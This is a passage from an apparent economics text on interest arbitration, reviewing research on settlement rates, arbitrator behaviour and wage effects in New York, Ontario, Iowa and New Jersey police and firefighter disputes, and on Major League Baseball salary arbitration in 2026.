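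Negotiators do learn from awards, however. In *Learning from the Interest Arbitration Experience*, Olson and Rau (1997) studied teacher bargaining in Wisconsin under final-offer arbitration. After an award, both sides changed their beliefs about arbitrators' preferences, and their next negotiated settlement reflected the change. This can make a deal easier to reach, because two parties who have seen the same award have less reason to disagree about what an arbitrator would award next.

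### New York after thirty years

Kochan and colleagues later compared the three experimental years with the period from 1995 to 2007, leaving out New York City.

| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Police negotiations that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Police negotiations that ended in an award | 31% | 9% |
| Firefighter negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Firefighter negotiations that ended in an award | 26% | 7% |

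The drop is too large to be a measurement error, but the later figures are rough. Nobody had counted how many contracts came up for negotiation each year, so Kochan and colleagues assumed that a third of the 423 police and firefighter units bargained annually. If units bargained every four years, the police award rate would be 12 percent instead of 9. We also can't tell when the rates fell, because the state labor board didn't collect systematic figures between 1976 and 1995, and a flood at the State Archives destroyed the records that did exist.

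Kochan and colleagues found no evidence of growing dependence on arbitration. This is true of the state as a whole, but the narcotic effect concerns whether a particular union and employer come to depend on arbitration after using it. The statewide rate can fall while a few pairs remain dependent. Buffalo's police and firefighters needed an arbitrator for nearly every contract after 1995, and Syracuse and Rochester were heavy users too. All three cities had relied heavily on the Taylor Law's dispute procedures in its early years, and they might have formed a habit then. But money troubles could also explain the pattern, since they can last for decades and arbitration was more common in cities that had them.

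Awards might also become less common for reasons other than better negotiation. For *State and Local Government Experience*, a 1983 review, Gershenfeld asked roughly ten lawyers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey why arbitration had recently fallen there, perhaps by half. They pointed to longer contracts, which come up for negotiation less often, and to cities so short of money that unions would give up raises for job security. They also said small towns had begun to copy one leading contract in their area. If an arbitrator wrote that contract, one award can set the pay in a dozen towns that report a negotiated settlement.

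Arbitration in New York also became slow. In 1976 an award came 300 days, on average, after the old contract ran out. By 2001 to 2006 the wait was 790 days for police and 751 for firefighters. A panel can't set terms for more than two years without the parties' consent, so most awards arrived after the contract they created had expired. Several people whom Kochan and colleagues interviewed blamed a state rule that keeps the old terms in force until there are new ones, which removes much of the urgency. Some parties may have settled to avoid the two-year delay.

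The law achieved legislators' main aim of preventing strikes. No police or firefighter unit stopped work completely in those thirty years. The labor board recorded twelve lesser incidents, such as sickouts, eight of them in Yonkers while the state was supervising that city's finances. Teachers in New York had the same strike ban and the same rule preserving old contracts, but no right to compulsory arbitration, and they struck 33 times between 1977 and 2007. Teachers and police differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that arbitration prevented strikes. Arbitration also seems to work better when the union accepts it. *Time to Tweak or Re-boot* (Chaykowski 2019) cites research on Canadian nurses which found that compulsory arbitration worked fairly well in Ontario, where their union accepted it, but failed to prevent stoppages in Alberta, where the union didn't.

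### Whether arbitration pays better than a deal

A union that expected a bigger raise from arbitration than from negotiation would have little reason to settle, so arbitration's effect on wages matters for negotiation as well as for city budgets. In New York, negotiated and arbitrated raises for police from 2001 to 2006 were nearly identical, at 3.3 to 3.6 percent. But arbitrators copy settlements and negotiators anticipate awards, so the raises would be similar even if arbitration had pushed up everyone's pay.

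Comparing states avoids that problem, but police pay already differed among them when they had barely begun to pass bargaining laws for public employees. In 1960, police earned 9.7 percent more in the states that would later adopt arbitration or fact-finding than in those that never passed a bargaining law. By 2000 the difference was 22.1 percent. Police pay followed almost the same path in arbitration states as in states that offered only mediation and fact-finding, so Kochan and colleagues credited the growing difference to collective bargaining, regardless of the procedure for resolving impasses. During the 1990s, real police wages rose 6.5 percent in New York, 5.9 percent in other arbitration states and 8.8 percent in mediation and fact-finding states.

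*Measuring the Effects of Arbitration on Wage Levels* (Ashenfelter and Hyslop, 1999) likewise found an average effect of about zero on police pay, though the effect varied considerably between states. Local officials in New York have complained for years that arbitration favors unions. The Empire Center's *Police and fire pay keep rising benefits sticky under arbitration* reviewed 136 awards from 2003 to 2012 as the law came up for renewal in 2013, and presented the officials' case that awards bring unaffordable raises and preserve costly work rules and benefits. The wage studies and the officials can both be right, because average wages don't reflect work rules, and some cities may pay much more than they otherwise would even if the average effect is zero.

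### Ontario's 42,926 settlements

The New York studies compare arbitration with weaker procedures. Researchers in Ontario compared it with the right to strike, using all 42,926 contract settlements that the province's labor ministry recorded from 1984 to 1993. Four provincial laws required arbitration of deadlocks for police, firefighters, health care workers and provincial government employees. Four others, including those covering schools, colleges and construction, allowed strikes. The researchers counted an impasse whenever a contract resulted from a strike, an arbitration award or a law ordering people back to work.

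The comparison group was the large number of private and public employees who were covered by Ontario's general labor law and could strike. Compared with that group, impasses were 8.7 percent more frequent among provincial government employees, 16.6 percent in health care and 21.7 percent among firefighters. The model estimated changes in the probability of an impasse, so these figures are best read as percentage points. The estimates control for the size of the bargaining unit, the union, occupation, part-time work, the length of the previous contract and the trend over time. Unlike most earlier Canadian research, the study included units with fewer than 200 employees, which accounted for 87 percent of the agreements.

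Statistical controls can't fully separate the effect of the law from the effect of the job, because the job largely determines which law applies. No Ontario firefighter could legally strike, for example, so we can't tell from the data how often firefighters would have deadlocked if they could. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing results within unions that had members under both kinds of law, since the same union staff often negotiate for both groups. All but one of these unions had clearly more impasses where arbitration was compulsory. The exception also had more, though the difference was less clear, and only 5.7 percent of its bargaining was under compulsory arbitration. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than the comparison between occupations, but a union's hospital members may still face a tougher employer than its factory members do.

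Hospitals had the highest arbitration rate within health care. Most of them bargained centrally, through an association of employers and a few large unions. When a hospital or union local opted out, arbitrators nearly always set terms in line with the central ones, and a local that expects this has little reason to look for its own solution. But central bargaining also inflates the count, because one failed central negotiation is recorded as an arbitration for every participating hospital. Health care supplied about three quarters of all the settlements under arbitration laws, so this affects the overall figures too. But centralization doesn't cause deadlock by itself. Construction unions in Ontario also bargained centrally but could strike, and they had fewer impasses than the comparison group.

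The researchers also thought they saw a narcotic effect. Unions that often bargained under arbitration laws struck more often when they were allowed to, as if their negotiators had forgotten how to settle. But temperament could again explain the pattern, since a militant union would go to arbitration often and strike often without either causing the other.

### The price of a strike threat

Unions sometimes have to carry out a strike threat. According to Chaykowski, the average public-sector strike in Canada from 1978 to 2008 lasted 32.5 days. Workers who lose a month's pay striking for a 1 percent raise need about eight years to earn it back. Strikes also hurt patients and commuters, who have no part in the negotiations. Chaykowski judged that strikes cost far more than arbitration, even though more disputes go to arbitration than would end in strikes.

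In Ontario units of 20 or fewer employees, an impasse was 9.5 times as likely under an arbitration law as under a law allowing strikes. In units of 500 or more, it was 3.5 times as likely. Small groups of workers usually have little power to strike, so under a strike law some of them probably had to accept whatever the employer offered. Those cases are recorded as freely negotiated settlements. Arbitration would have given those workers a way to refuse. Part of the difference between the two systems may therefore come from disputes that arbitration made possible, rather than from a loss of skill or will to negotiate.

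Arbitration also has less visible drawbacks. It usually takes much longer than a strike. Chaykowski also cites a 1998 study by Hebdon and Stern, who found that Ontario government and health care workers under strike bans filed more grievances than other public employees. Arbitration may have shifted some of the conflict from negotiations to disputes over what the contract meant.

Ontario has tried a middle course in which the two sides, or a labor board, designate some employees as essential and the rest may strike. It applied this to provincial employees from 1994, but moved corrections officers to arbitration in 2016. According to research that Chaykowski reviews, the approach encourages voluntary settlements. But it works only if the right number of employees are designated, because a strike puts little pressure on the employer when too many must keep working, and the public loses services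 it needs when too few do.

### Ontario since the 1990s

Ontario's arbitration rate rose while New York's fell. According to Chaykowski's figures, arbitrators settled 3 to 20 percent of Ontario's public-sector contracts a year between 2001 and 2009, and 13 to 35 percent a year between 2010 and 2017. Campolieti and Riddell (2019), in *Interest arbitration and the narcotic effect*, studied contracts for Ontario's police, firefighters and hospitals from 1981 to 2012, a much longer period than earlier studies covered. They found a narcotic effect in all three sectors, even though some used arbitration far more often than others.

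Campolieti and Riddell account for quarrelsome pairs by giving each pair its own lasting tendency to use arbitration, then estimating whether an award in the last round raises the chance of another beyond that tendency. They also model the starting point, because many pairs had been bargaining for years before the record begins in 1981, and a quarrelsome pair was likely to be in arbitration in its first recorded round. Treating that first award as chance would make some of the pair's lasting tendency look like an effect of past awards. Their study is the best field evidence that the narcotic effect is real. The estimate could still be off if a combative mayor, or anything else, sours relations for a few rounds and then passes, because the model assumes that each pair's tendency is permanent.

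Ontario introduced mediation-arbitration, in which the parties try mediation first and go to arbitration if it fails, for firefighters but not for police. Campolieti and Riddell (2020), in *Does Mediation-Arbitration Reduce Arbitration Rates*, compared the change in arbitration use in the two groups to cancel out anything that affected both, such as a recession. Arbitration rose among firefighters relative to police. Farber and Katz had predicted something like this, because a mediator who may later write the award reveals what she thinks. The parties may also be less frank with her because they fear she will use what they say against them.

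Mediation by arbitrators has sometimes gone well. On New York's panels, the chair often mediates between the two party-appointed members after the hearing, and some cases end in a unanimous award. By then the parties have already presented their cases, so they have less to hide. In Massachusetts, a joint committee of unions and municipalities took on 221 police and firefighter disputes in its first year and a half. It could mediate, send issues back for more talks or order arbitration. Because it could also withhold arbitration, neither side could plan on it. Gershenfeld reported that only seven disputes went to arbitration, compared with 97 in the two years before.

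Predictable awards may explain why Ontario's firefighters have so many impasses. In a case reported in HR Law Canada's *Interest Arbitration*, an arbitrator gave firefighters in Sudbury the same wage rate as the city's police for 2024 and ordered that parity continue through 2026. A union that can count on parity from an arbitrator has no reason to accept less, and a city council that dislikes parity may prefer to have someone else impose it.

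### Iowa's final-offer law

Iowa's system differed from both New York's and Ontario's. Its 1974 law covered all public employees below the rank of supervisor and used final-offer arbitration, issue by issue. On each issue, the arbitrator could also choose the recommendation of a fact-finder who had already heard the case. Hoh (2009), who had run the state's mediation program, reported in *The Interest Arbitration Voluntary Settlement Success Story in the Iowa Public Sector* that an average of 3.72 percent of bargaining units a year needed an arbitration award between 1975 and 2008. The rate peaked at about 7 percent in the second year and was just over 1 percent in the last two.

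These percentages make Iowa look too good in any comparison with New York, because Hoh divided awards by all existing units, including those with no contract to negotiate that year. A fairer measure is awards as a share of requests for help with an impasse, which was about 8 percent in 1975–76, 11 percent the following year and under 3 percent in 2007–08. This share also declined after a brief early rise, much as Chelius and Extejt found.

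The fact-finder's role is hard to explain if uncertainty is what makes people settle. Arbitrators chose the fact-finder's recommendation more than 80 percent of the time, so parties who had read it could be fairly sure of the result. Many settled anyway, perhaps because a hearing would have cost money and probably delivered the same terms. Iowa could evidently keep arbitration rare without this third option. After the legislature removed fact-finding from teachers' disputes in 1991, awards across the state rose from 30 to 53 in the next year, but the average rate over the five years after the change was 3.6 percent of units, compared with 4.2 percent over the five years before.

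Other features of the system probably helped. The labor board wouldn't let a party give the arbitrator an offer that it hadn't already made to the other side. This directly countered the chilling effect, because nobody could save a better offer for the hearing. The law barred arbitrators from mediating, but the board kept its own mediators working until the day of the award. Tight deadlines, predictable school funding and a short list of negotiable subjects gave the parties less time to fight and fewer things to fight about. In 2008 Governor Chet Culver vetoed a bill to lengthen that list, partly because so few disputes were reaching arbitration.

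In 2017, the legislature made base wages the only subject that employers must negotiate for most employees outside public safety. It also barred arbitrators from raising those wages in any year by more than 3 percent or the rate of inflation, whichever is lower. Low arbitration rates since then are poor evidence for the final-offer rule, because unions can win so little from an arbitrator.

Even the earlier record can't show whether the choice between conventional and final-offer arbitration itself affected how often negotiations ended in arbitration. Gershenfeld reported that in the 1970s about 30 percent did so in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which used conventional arbitration, compared with 6 to 16 percent in four final-offer states. But New York's rate later fell to 7 to 9 percent under conventional arbitration. Chaykowski called the evidence on the two rules mixed.

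### How much each effect matters

The strongest field evidence for the chilling effect is the Ontario comparison of the same unions under different laws. It supports a real effect when the alternative to arbitration is a legal strike, though the hospitals and the weakest unions probably make the headline figures too high. New York's early experience suggests a smaller effect when the alternative is fact-finding, and mediators offset part of it. The evidence is all indirect, because these studies counted deadlocks without tracking what each side conceded during negotiations.

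The evidence for a narcotic effect is less consistent. It faded in New York and Iowa, was weak among British Columbia's teachers and persisted in Ontario. But even a real habit may raise the overall arbitration rate only slightly. Suppose that 10 percent of the pairs that settled last time go to arbitration now, compared with 20 percent of those that had an award. The overall rate then levels off at about 11 percent, only one point higher than with no habit, because few pairs have a recent award. For the rate to reach 20 percent, 60 percent of the pairs with an award would have to return to arbitration the next time. A chilling effect, by contrast, reaches every negotiation, including those between parties that have never used arbitration.

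## Police pay in New Jersey: how arbitrators decide under both rules

Comparing the two rules within New Jersey is cleaner than comparing them across states, because the same pool of arbitrators decided the state's police pay disputes under both rules for almost twenty years.

The state gave public employees the right to bargain in 1968, but not the right to strike, and talks often continued long after towns had set their annual budgets. The New Jersey Fire and Police Arbitration Act of 1977 required the two sides to begin bargaining at least 120 days before the employer's budget deadline. If they had no deal 60 days before the deadline, they could agree to use conventional arbitration. If they couldn't agree on that, the law required final-offer arbitration, with all the economic issues in a single package.

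A state commission sent the parties a list of seven arbitrators. Each side could strike up to three names and rank the rest, and the commission appointed whoever ranked highest overall, according to Kong, Silveira and Tang in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*. An arbitrator known for favoring one side would soon have stopped getting cases.

### Why unions won about two cases in three

In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983) collected 324 police awards made under the final-offer rule and 99 made under the conventional rule in the law's first three years. Unions won 69 percent of the final-offer cases, which led some people to question whether the arbitrators were impartial.

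The win rate alone can't settle that, but the conventional awards give independent evidence of what the arbitrators thought was right.

| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employer offer (final-offer cases) | 5.0% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Average union offer (final-offer cases) | 7.1% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Average conventional award | 6.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Share of final-offer cases that employers won | 32% | 35% | 27% |
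| Share that impartial arbitrators would have given them | 42% | 30% | 30% |

In 1980, the average union asked for only 0.3 points more than arbitrators typically awarded when they were free to choose, while the average employer offered 2.6 points less. An impartial arbitrator would therefore usually have found the union's offer closer to her ideal award. The bottom row of the table gives a rough estimate of how often she would have chosen the employer's offer. It assumes that ideal awards followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread as that year's conventional awards, and that every case had the average offers.

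Ashenfelter and Bloom did this more carefully, case by case. Employers should win more often as the midpoint of the two offers rises, so the researchers could use the pattern of wins to estimate the arbitrators' average ideal award and how widely their ideal awards varied. The 1980 final-offer decisions implied an average ideal award of 8.3 percent, the same as the average conventional award. Ashenfelter and Bloom also found no sign in 1979 or 1980 that arbitrators favored one side when both offers were equally far from their ideal award.

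In 1978, employers became less likely to win when unions asked for more, the opposite of what should happen if arbitrators choose the closer offer. Ashenfelter and Bloom blamed confusion over a state cap on municipal spending. Employers argued that the cap limited police raises too, until the courts ruled that it didn't. That explanation may be right, but 1978 had the most cases, so the evidence of impartiality is weaker than the other two years suggest.

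The match between the two sets of decisions is also some evidence that arbitrators don't split the difference. Under the final-offer rule, the offers may pull an arbitrator's ideal award toward their midpoint but not past it, so they can't change which offer is closer. Her choices therefore reflect what she thought before she saw the offers. If the conventional awards look the same, the offers probably had little influence on those either. Still, there were few conventional cases, their offers weren't on record, and the parties had chosen the rule themselves. When Ashenfelter and Bloom added facts such as each town's taxes and debt, the two sets of decisions sometimes no longer matched. In *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (1988), Bloom later conceded that the comparison wasn't a particularly strong test of splitting the difference.

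Unions could have made cautious offers because they feared losing or because they underestimated how generous arbitrators would be. Ashenfelter and Bloom leaned toward the first explanation, since final-offer awards varied less than conventional ones and unions seemed willing to accept lower raises in exchange for less variation. In 1979, final-offer awards averaged 7.6 percent and conventional awards 8.6 percent. But the difference was small in 1980, and in 1978 final-offer awards were slightly higher.

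Kong and colleagues studied 586 police and firefighter cases from 1978 to 1995, of which unions won 63 percent, and estimated how much the unions disliked risk. They then simulated what would have happened if the unions had been indifferent to risk. The average union offer would have risen from 8.1 to 8.7 percent, and unions would have won only half the time. The average award would have fallen slightly, from 7.6 to 7.4 percent, partly because employers would have responded to higher demands with lower offers. In the simpler model described earlier, a union more cautious than the city got a lower average award, so whether caution raises or lowers the average award depends on the model. Either way, caution weakens a union in negotiation. Kong and colleagues estimated that the typical union would have accepted a guaranteed 6.6 percent to avoid arbitration, even though it could expect an average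 award of 7.6 percent.

Inexperience may explain some of this apparent fear. In *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl found that the parties constructed and presented their offers less successfully when they didn't hire an expert, such as a lawyer. When Kong and colleagues looked only at cases in which both sides had an expert, their estimate of the unions' risk aversion fell by almost half.

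### How much the offers influence an arbitrator

Records of real disputes can't easily show whether arbitrators follow the offers, because the parties base their offers on the award they expect. Bazerman and Farber (1985), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, avoided this problem by asking professional arbitrators to decide 25 invented cases in which the offers were unrelated to the facts. For example, the facts might support a raise of 7 percent while the two sides proposed 9 and 10.

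The awards depended much more on the facts than on the offers. Bazerman and Farber estimated that the arbitrator's ideal award got about 75 percent of the weight when the offers were one point apart, and 93 percent when they were 12 points apart. If the midpoint of the offers were two points above the ideal award, it would raise the actual award by about half a point when the offers were close together, but by only 0.15 points when they were far apart. Using the same 25 cases, Farber and Bazerman found that arbitrators had much the same idea of an appropriate award under both rules.

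Bloom thought the cases were too artificial. Of the 1,522 conventional awards, 25 percent exactly matched one side's offer and another 13 percent fell outside the range between the offers. Both are uncommon in practice. He suspected some offers had looked like typing errors.

For his own experiment, Bloom used four real New Jersey police disputes. He gave each arbitrator the bargaining history, both sides' arguments, their statistics and the criteria in state law. Different arbitrators received the same file with different offers, all close enough to the real ones for the arguments to support them. He sent out 527 cases and got 55 decisions back. These were the results for North Bergen:

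| Employer's offer | Union's offer | Midpoint | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 3.5% | 9% | 6.25% | 5.7% |
| 0% | 9% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Across the four disputes, each one-point increase in the midpoint between the two offers raised the award by 0.88 points. Once Bloom accounted for the midpoint, knowing which city's facts the arbitrator had read barely helped predict the award. He also found no evidence that arbitrators gave less weight to offers that were far apart. Yet only eight of the 55 awards were exactly at the midpoint. He concluded that individual arbitrators probably consider the facts, but weigh them so differently from one another that the effects look like random noise, leaving only the tendency to split the difference.

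Bazerman and Farber replied that offers in real disputes already reflect the facts. If a town can afford a large raise, both sides' offers will be high, and an arbitrator who follows the offers is indirectly following the facts. This is a good argument about how much the facts matter overall, but it doesn't explain Bloom's 0.88, because the awards moved when he changed only the offers and kept the facts about each city the same.

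With 55 decisions, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.4. Even 0.3 is more weight than Bazerman and Farber found for offers a point apart. Perhaps arbitrators trust offers that look believable and ignore those that clash with the facts. The offers Bloom studied were all believable, as most real ones are. If this explanation is right, a party gains little from an absurd demand but could gain a lot from a moderately inflated one.

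Neither experiment paid the arbitrators or affected anyone's wages. In a comment published with Bloom's study, Morris Horowitz, an economist who also worked as an arbitrator, wrote that he had received six such surveys in a year and hadn't thought equally hard about each. He also described awards that the parties had secretly agreed on beforehand. A mayor and a union leader who can't admit to a compromise ask the arbitrator to impose it, and state "final positions" on either side of the agreed figure. Horowitz thought arbitrators who were used to doing this might readily split the difference in an academic exercise. This practice also means that some real awards near the midpoint are negotiated settlements.

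### Over-optimism and the settlement rate

Bazerman and Farber made their 1987 calculations of the bargaining range, described earlier, to test whether over-optimism explains why negotiations fail. Over-optimism narrows the range, so it should prevent more deals under the rule that already has the narrower range.

For parties who would each give up a point to avoid the risk, the range was 1.78 points under conventional arbitration and 0.74 under final-offer arbitration. If the union expects an award one point higher than the employer does, the range shrinks to 0.78 points under the conventional rule and disappears under the final-offer rule. Over-optimism alone would therefore have caused more disputes under the final-offer rule, but earlier studies had found fewer.

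Bazerman and Farber repeated the calculation for arbitrators who, like Bloom's, relied heavily on the offers. They cut the weight on the ideal award from 74 percent to 25 percent when the offers are close together. The bargaining range didn't change, because the parties would push their offers further apart, to about 45 points, until the arbitrator relied on her own view as much as before. The results also count against simple models in which an employer refuses a deal to prove that it can't afford it, because these models predict fewer disputes where the parties lose more by going to arbitration.

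Over-optimism might still be part of the answer if the final-offer rule reduces it. Bazerman and Farber cited laboratory evidence that the rule encourages negotiators to consider the other side's point of view.

A later change in New Jersey's law casts doubt on the calculations, and on whether settlement rates differed in the first place. In 1996, the state made conventional arbitration the default because of a perception that the final-offer rule favored unions. Kong and colleagues collected 119 conventional cases from the next five years. The offers were 2.5 points apart on average, not the 10 to 16 points that Bazerman and Farber had calculated for most levels of caution. Conventional arbitration evidently still encouraged more extreme demands, because the gap was much wider than the 0.9 points that Kong and colleagues' simulation predicted for the same cases under the final-offer rule.

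Yet the number of awards hardly changed. If the final-offer rule were much better at producing settlements, dropping it should have sent more disputes to arbitration. Typical raises had also fallen by about half since the law's early years, so other changes might have hidden an increase. But this before-and-after comparison within one state is at least as informative as the comparisons between states that had suggested a large difference.

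Kong and colleagues also estimated which rule produced better awards, defining the ideal raise as the one that would best serve the public interest under New Jersey law. They found that arbitrators could learn more from the parties' offers under the final-offer rule, because exaggerating was riskier. But having to choose one of the offers reduced accuracy by more than the extra information improved it. In their simulations, awards missed the ideal raise by an average of 0.35 points under the final-offer rule and 0.19 under the conventional one. Nobody can observe the ideal raise, so these figures depend on the model, including its assumption that a conventional arbitrator awards whatever she thinks is right after considering the offers. If she splits the difference to save effort or to please both sides, the conventional rule's advantage would be smaller.

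### What police did after losing

Police who lose an arbitration can't legally strike, but they have some control over how hard they work. In *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (2006), Mas matched 383 final-offer cases in 255 New Jersey cities with monthly FBI crime records. He compared how many crimes police solved by making an arrest in the year before each award and the year after. In the year before, cities where the union later won and cities where it later lost had similar rates of crime and solved crimes, so it is unlikely that arbitrators were punishing police who already performed badly.

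After a win, police solved about 6 more crimes a month per 100,000 residents, allowing for statewide trends. After a loss, they solved about 10 fewer. The difference of nearly 16 is 12 percent of the average rate. It appeared after a few months and lasted for about a year. Police solved as many murders and rapes as before, but fewer assaults, robberies and property crimes. In court records, which cover only some of the years, people arrested after a loss were less likely to be jailed and received shorter sentences, even when the charges were the same. Mas suggested that officers may have cooperated less with prosecutors.

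The effect on crime is less certain. Reported crime rose by about 5.5 percent after unions lost, but the difference between those cities and cities where unions won could easily have been due to chance. Fewer arrests might also be harmless if some of the earlier arrests were unnecessary.

Lower pay doesn't fully explain the drop in performance. When police lost, their performance depended on what they had asked for as well as on the raise they got. If two forces each received a 5 percent raise, the one that had demanded 8 percent would typically perform worse afterward than the one that had demanded 6. When police won, the size of the employer's offer didn't affect their performance. Police seem to have judged a losing award against the raise they thought they deserved. They complied with the award by continuing to work under the new contract, but no contract can specify how much effort to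 put into solving a burglary.

Final-offer arbitration always rejects one side's claim, but the New Jersey figures suggest that compromise may not do less damage. In Mas's data, about a third of police unions lost, and the award in those cases averaged 1.4 points below the union's demand. In the conventional cases after 1996, awards averaged about 1.5 points below the demand. Officers in the conventional cases may have been less disappointed if they understood that the demand was inflated. But if their union had told them it was the only fair figure, compromise could have left more police forces aggrieved than the final-offer rule did. Mas studied only final-offer cases, so his results can't show which effect is larger.

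## Baseball and ice hockey salaries

In Major League Baseball salary arbitration, a player and his club argue about one figure for one season, so the gap between their final offers is easy to measure. The gap is harder to measure in police contracts, which bundle wages with pensions, hours and staffing. The clubs and the players' union have used the final-offer rule since 1974. By the end of the 2026 hearings, arbitrators had decided 640 cases, according to the Associated Press (2026).

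### How a case reaches the panel

A player belongs to one club for his first six years in the major leagues, unless it trades or releases him. The league's own account, *MLB makes initial CBA proposal to address competitive balance* (2026), calls this the reserve system. For roughly the first three years, the club can pay him close to the league minimum, which was $780,000 in 2026. After six, he becomes a free agent and can sign with anyone. Arbitration covers the years in between, when he still can't leave but can make the club justify what it pays him. Among players with at least two years of service but less than three, the 22 percent with the most service time qualify for arbitration early.

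If a player and his club haven't agreed on a salary by a deadline in early January, each side submits a figure. They can still settle before the hearing. If they don't, three arbitrators hear both sides and choose one of the figures, usually by the next day and without giving reasons.

Under the labor agreement between the league and the union, the panel may consider the player's performance last season and over his career, his past pay, his injuries, the club's recent results and the pay of comparable players. It may not consider the club's finances, salaries in other sports, or any offers the two sides made during negotiation. Police arbitrators have to weigh a town's ability to pay against pay in nearby towns, but baseball's negotiators settled that question in the rules. The ban on mentioning earlier offers also weakens one cause of the chilling effect, because a club that offered $5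 million in December can file at $4 million in January without the panel knowing. Iowa's labor board took the opposite approach to the same problem and refused any final offer that a party hadn't already made to the other side.

If the player files at $5 million and the club at $4 million, the panel has to decide only whether he is worth more or less than the midpoint, $4.5 million. Economists assume this closer-offer rule in their models, so baseball is a good place to compare the models with real offers.

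Baseball switched from single arbitrators to three-person panels, which should have made offers more moderate. A panel decides by majority, so the parties have to guess the middle of three opinions. If the arbitrators formed their opinions independently, the middle one would be one and a half times as likely as a single arbitrator's to fall very close to the median. By the formula derived earlier, the equilibrium gap between the offers would then shrink by a third. The real effect is probably smaller, because all three arbitrators hear the same arguments.

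### Tarik Skubal against the Detroit Tigers

Tarik Skubal, then a pitcher for the Detroit Tigers, won the American League's award for best pitcher in both 2024 and 2025. He earned $10.15 million in 2025, according to CBS Sports. For 2026 he asked for $32 million and the Tigers offered $19 million. The $13 million gap was the largest in the history of baseball arbitration. *3 takeaways from arbitration deadline* (2026) pointed out that the midpoint, $25.5 million, would matter more at the hearing than either figure. Skubal had to show that he was worth a dollar more than the midpoint, and the Tigers that he was worth a dollar less.

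Each figure looks reasonable beside a different group of players. Before Skubal, the highest one-year salary for a pitcher in his arbitration years was the $19.75 million that David Price got from the Tigers in 2015. Skubal's agent, Scott Boras, compared him with free agents, including Blake Snell, whose contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers averages $36.4 million a year. Under the labor agreement, panels must "give particular attention" to players with at most about one more year of service than the player in the case, which would normally make Snell a weak comparison. But that rule doesn't apply to players with five or more years of service, and Skubal had more than five. Click2Houston's *Tarik Skubal wins salary arbitration case, will be paid record $32 million* reports that Boras said the case was about rights under the labor agreement.

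The panel awarded Skubal $32 million the day after the hearing. The previous record for a salary decided at a hearing was $19.9 million. We know that the panel preferred his figure, but not how much it thought he was worth. It had to award $32 million if it valued him at $26 million, but would have had to award $19 million if it valued him at $25 million. Under conventional arbitration, that $1 million difference of opinion might have changed his salary by $1 million instead of $13 million.

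Offers this far apart imply a lot of uncertainty about what the panel would think. In the basic model, the equilibrium gap between offers is about 2.5 standard deviations of the award the panel considers ideal. Dividing $13 million by 2.5 gives a standard deviation of about $5.2 million. Both sides would then have thought there was a two-in-three chance that the panel's own figure was between $20.3 million and $30.7 million.

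That calculation assumes that both sides cared only about the average result, had the same beliefs about the panel, and that those beliefs followed a bell curve. If the sides were cautious, they were more uncertain than the calculation implies. If each side would have given up half a standard deviation to avoid the gamble, the same offers imply a standard deviation of about $10.3 million. Over-optimism would mean they were less uncertain, because it can push offers apart even when each side feels fairly sure of the result.

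The bell curve is the hardest assumption to believe. A panel that accepted the comparison with free agents would probably have valued Skubal at close to $30 million, and one that rejected it might have valued him at close to $20 million. Few panels would have chosen a figure in the middle. The more general version of the formula doesn't need a bell curve, and it implies about an 8 percent chance that the panel's figure lay between $25 million and $26 million. If the Tigers had offered $2 million more, the midpoint would have risen by $1 million and their chance of winning by about 8 percentage points. With $13 million at stake, that increase would have been worth about $1 million to them. But they would also have paid $2 million more whenever they won, or about half the time, which cancels the benefit. If arbitrators seldom hold opinions near the midpoint, a concession adds little to the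 chance of winning, and neither side has much reason to moderate its offer.

### The other cases in 2026

Eighteen players exchanged figures with their clubs in January 2026. theScore's *2026 Major League Baseball Salary Arbitration Winners and Losers* lists the twelve cases that panels decided. The table below orders them by the gap between the two figures, as a share of the midpoint. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

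| Player | Asked | Offered | Gap as share of midpoint | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarik Skubal, Detroit | 32.000 | 19.000 | 51% | Player |
| Yainer Diaz, Houston | 4.500 | 3.000 | 40% | Player |
| Graham Ashcraft, Cincinnati | 1.750 | 1.250 | 33% | Player |
| Eric Lauer, Toronto | 5.750 | 4.400 | 27% | Club |
| Edwin Uceta, Tampa Bay | 1.525 | 1.200 | 24% | Player |
| Kyle Bradish, Baltimore | 3.550 | 2.875 | 21% | Player |
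| Kris Bubic, Kansas City | 6.150 | 5.150 | 18% | Player |
| Calvin Faucher, Miami | 2.050 | 1.800 | 13% | Club |
| Keegan Akin, Baltimore | 3.375 | 2.975 | 13% | Club |
| Reid Detmers, Los Angeles Angels | 2.925 | 2.625 | 11% | Club |
| Dylan Lee, Atlanta | 2.200 | 2.000 | 10% | Player |
| Tyler Stephenson, Cincinnati | 6.800 | 6.550 | 4% | Player |

Skubal's case was very unusual. Across all eighteen pairs of figures, the median gap was $500,000, or about 14 percent of the midpoint. By the same rough calculation as before, the typical player and club could predict the panel's opinion with an error whose standard deviation was only 5 or 6 percent. That is believable in a sport that records every pitch and publishes nearly every salary. Baseball's offers are moderate, as Stevens hoped, but good information about comparable players may be much of the reason.

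Players won six of the seven cases in which the gap was more than 15 percent, and only two of the other five. Low offers from clubs explain the wide gaps better than greedy demands from players, who should have lost most of those cases if they had asked for too much. But a dozen cases can't establish much.

No panel decided the other six cases, almost certainly because the two sides settled. The median gap in those six was 12 percent, compared with 19 percent in the cases that went to a decision. Stevens's theory predicts wider gaps in the cases that settle, but a wide gap can also reflect over-optimism, which may leave no bargaining range.

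### Most players settle

About 150 players agreed to terms on deadline day in 2026, and eighteen others exchanged figures. About 7 percent of these players needed a panel's decision, though the true rate was lower because some players had signed earlier. The 7 percent figure is close to the rates in the early years of arbitration in New York City and among New York's police and firefighters after 1995, although those groups used conventional arbitration. The number of players who exchanged figures fell from 33 in 2023 to 23 in 2024 and 17 in 2025, then rose to 18 in 2026. Panels and single arbitrators have decided about twelve cases a year since 1974, so the number decided in 2026 was typical.

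Arbitration also affects players who settle. Awards and negotiated pay follow each other, as they do for police in New York, so Skubal's win will probably raise what a few outstanding pitchers can ask for, even if they never have a hearing.

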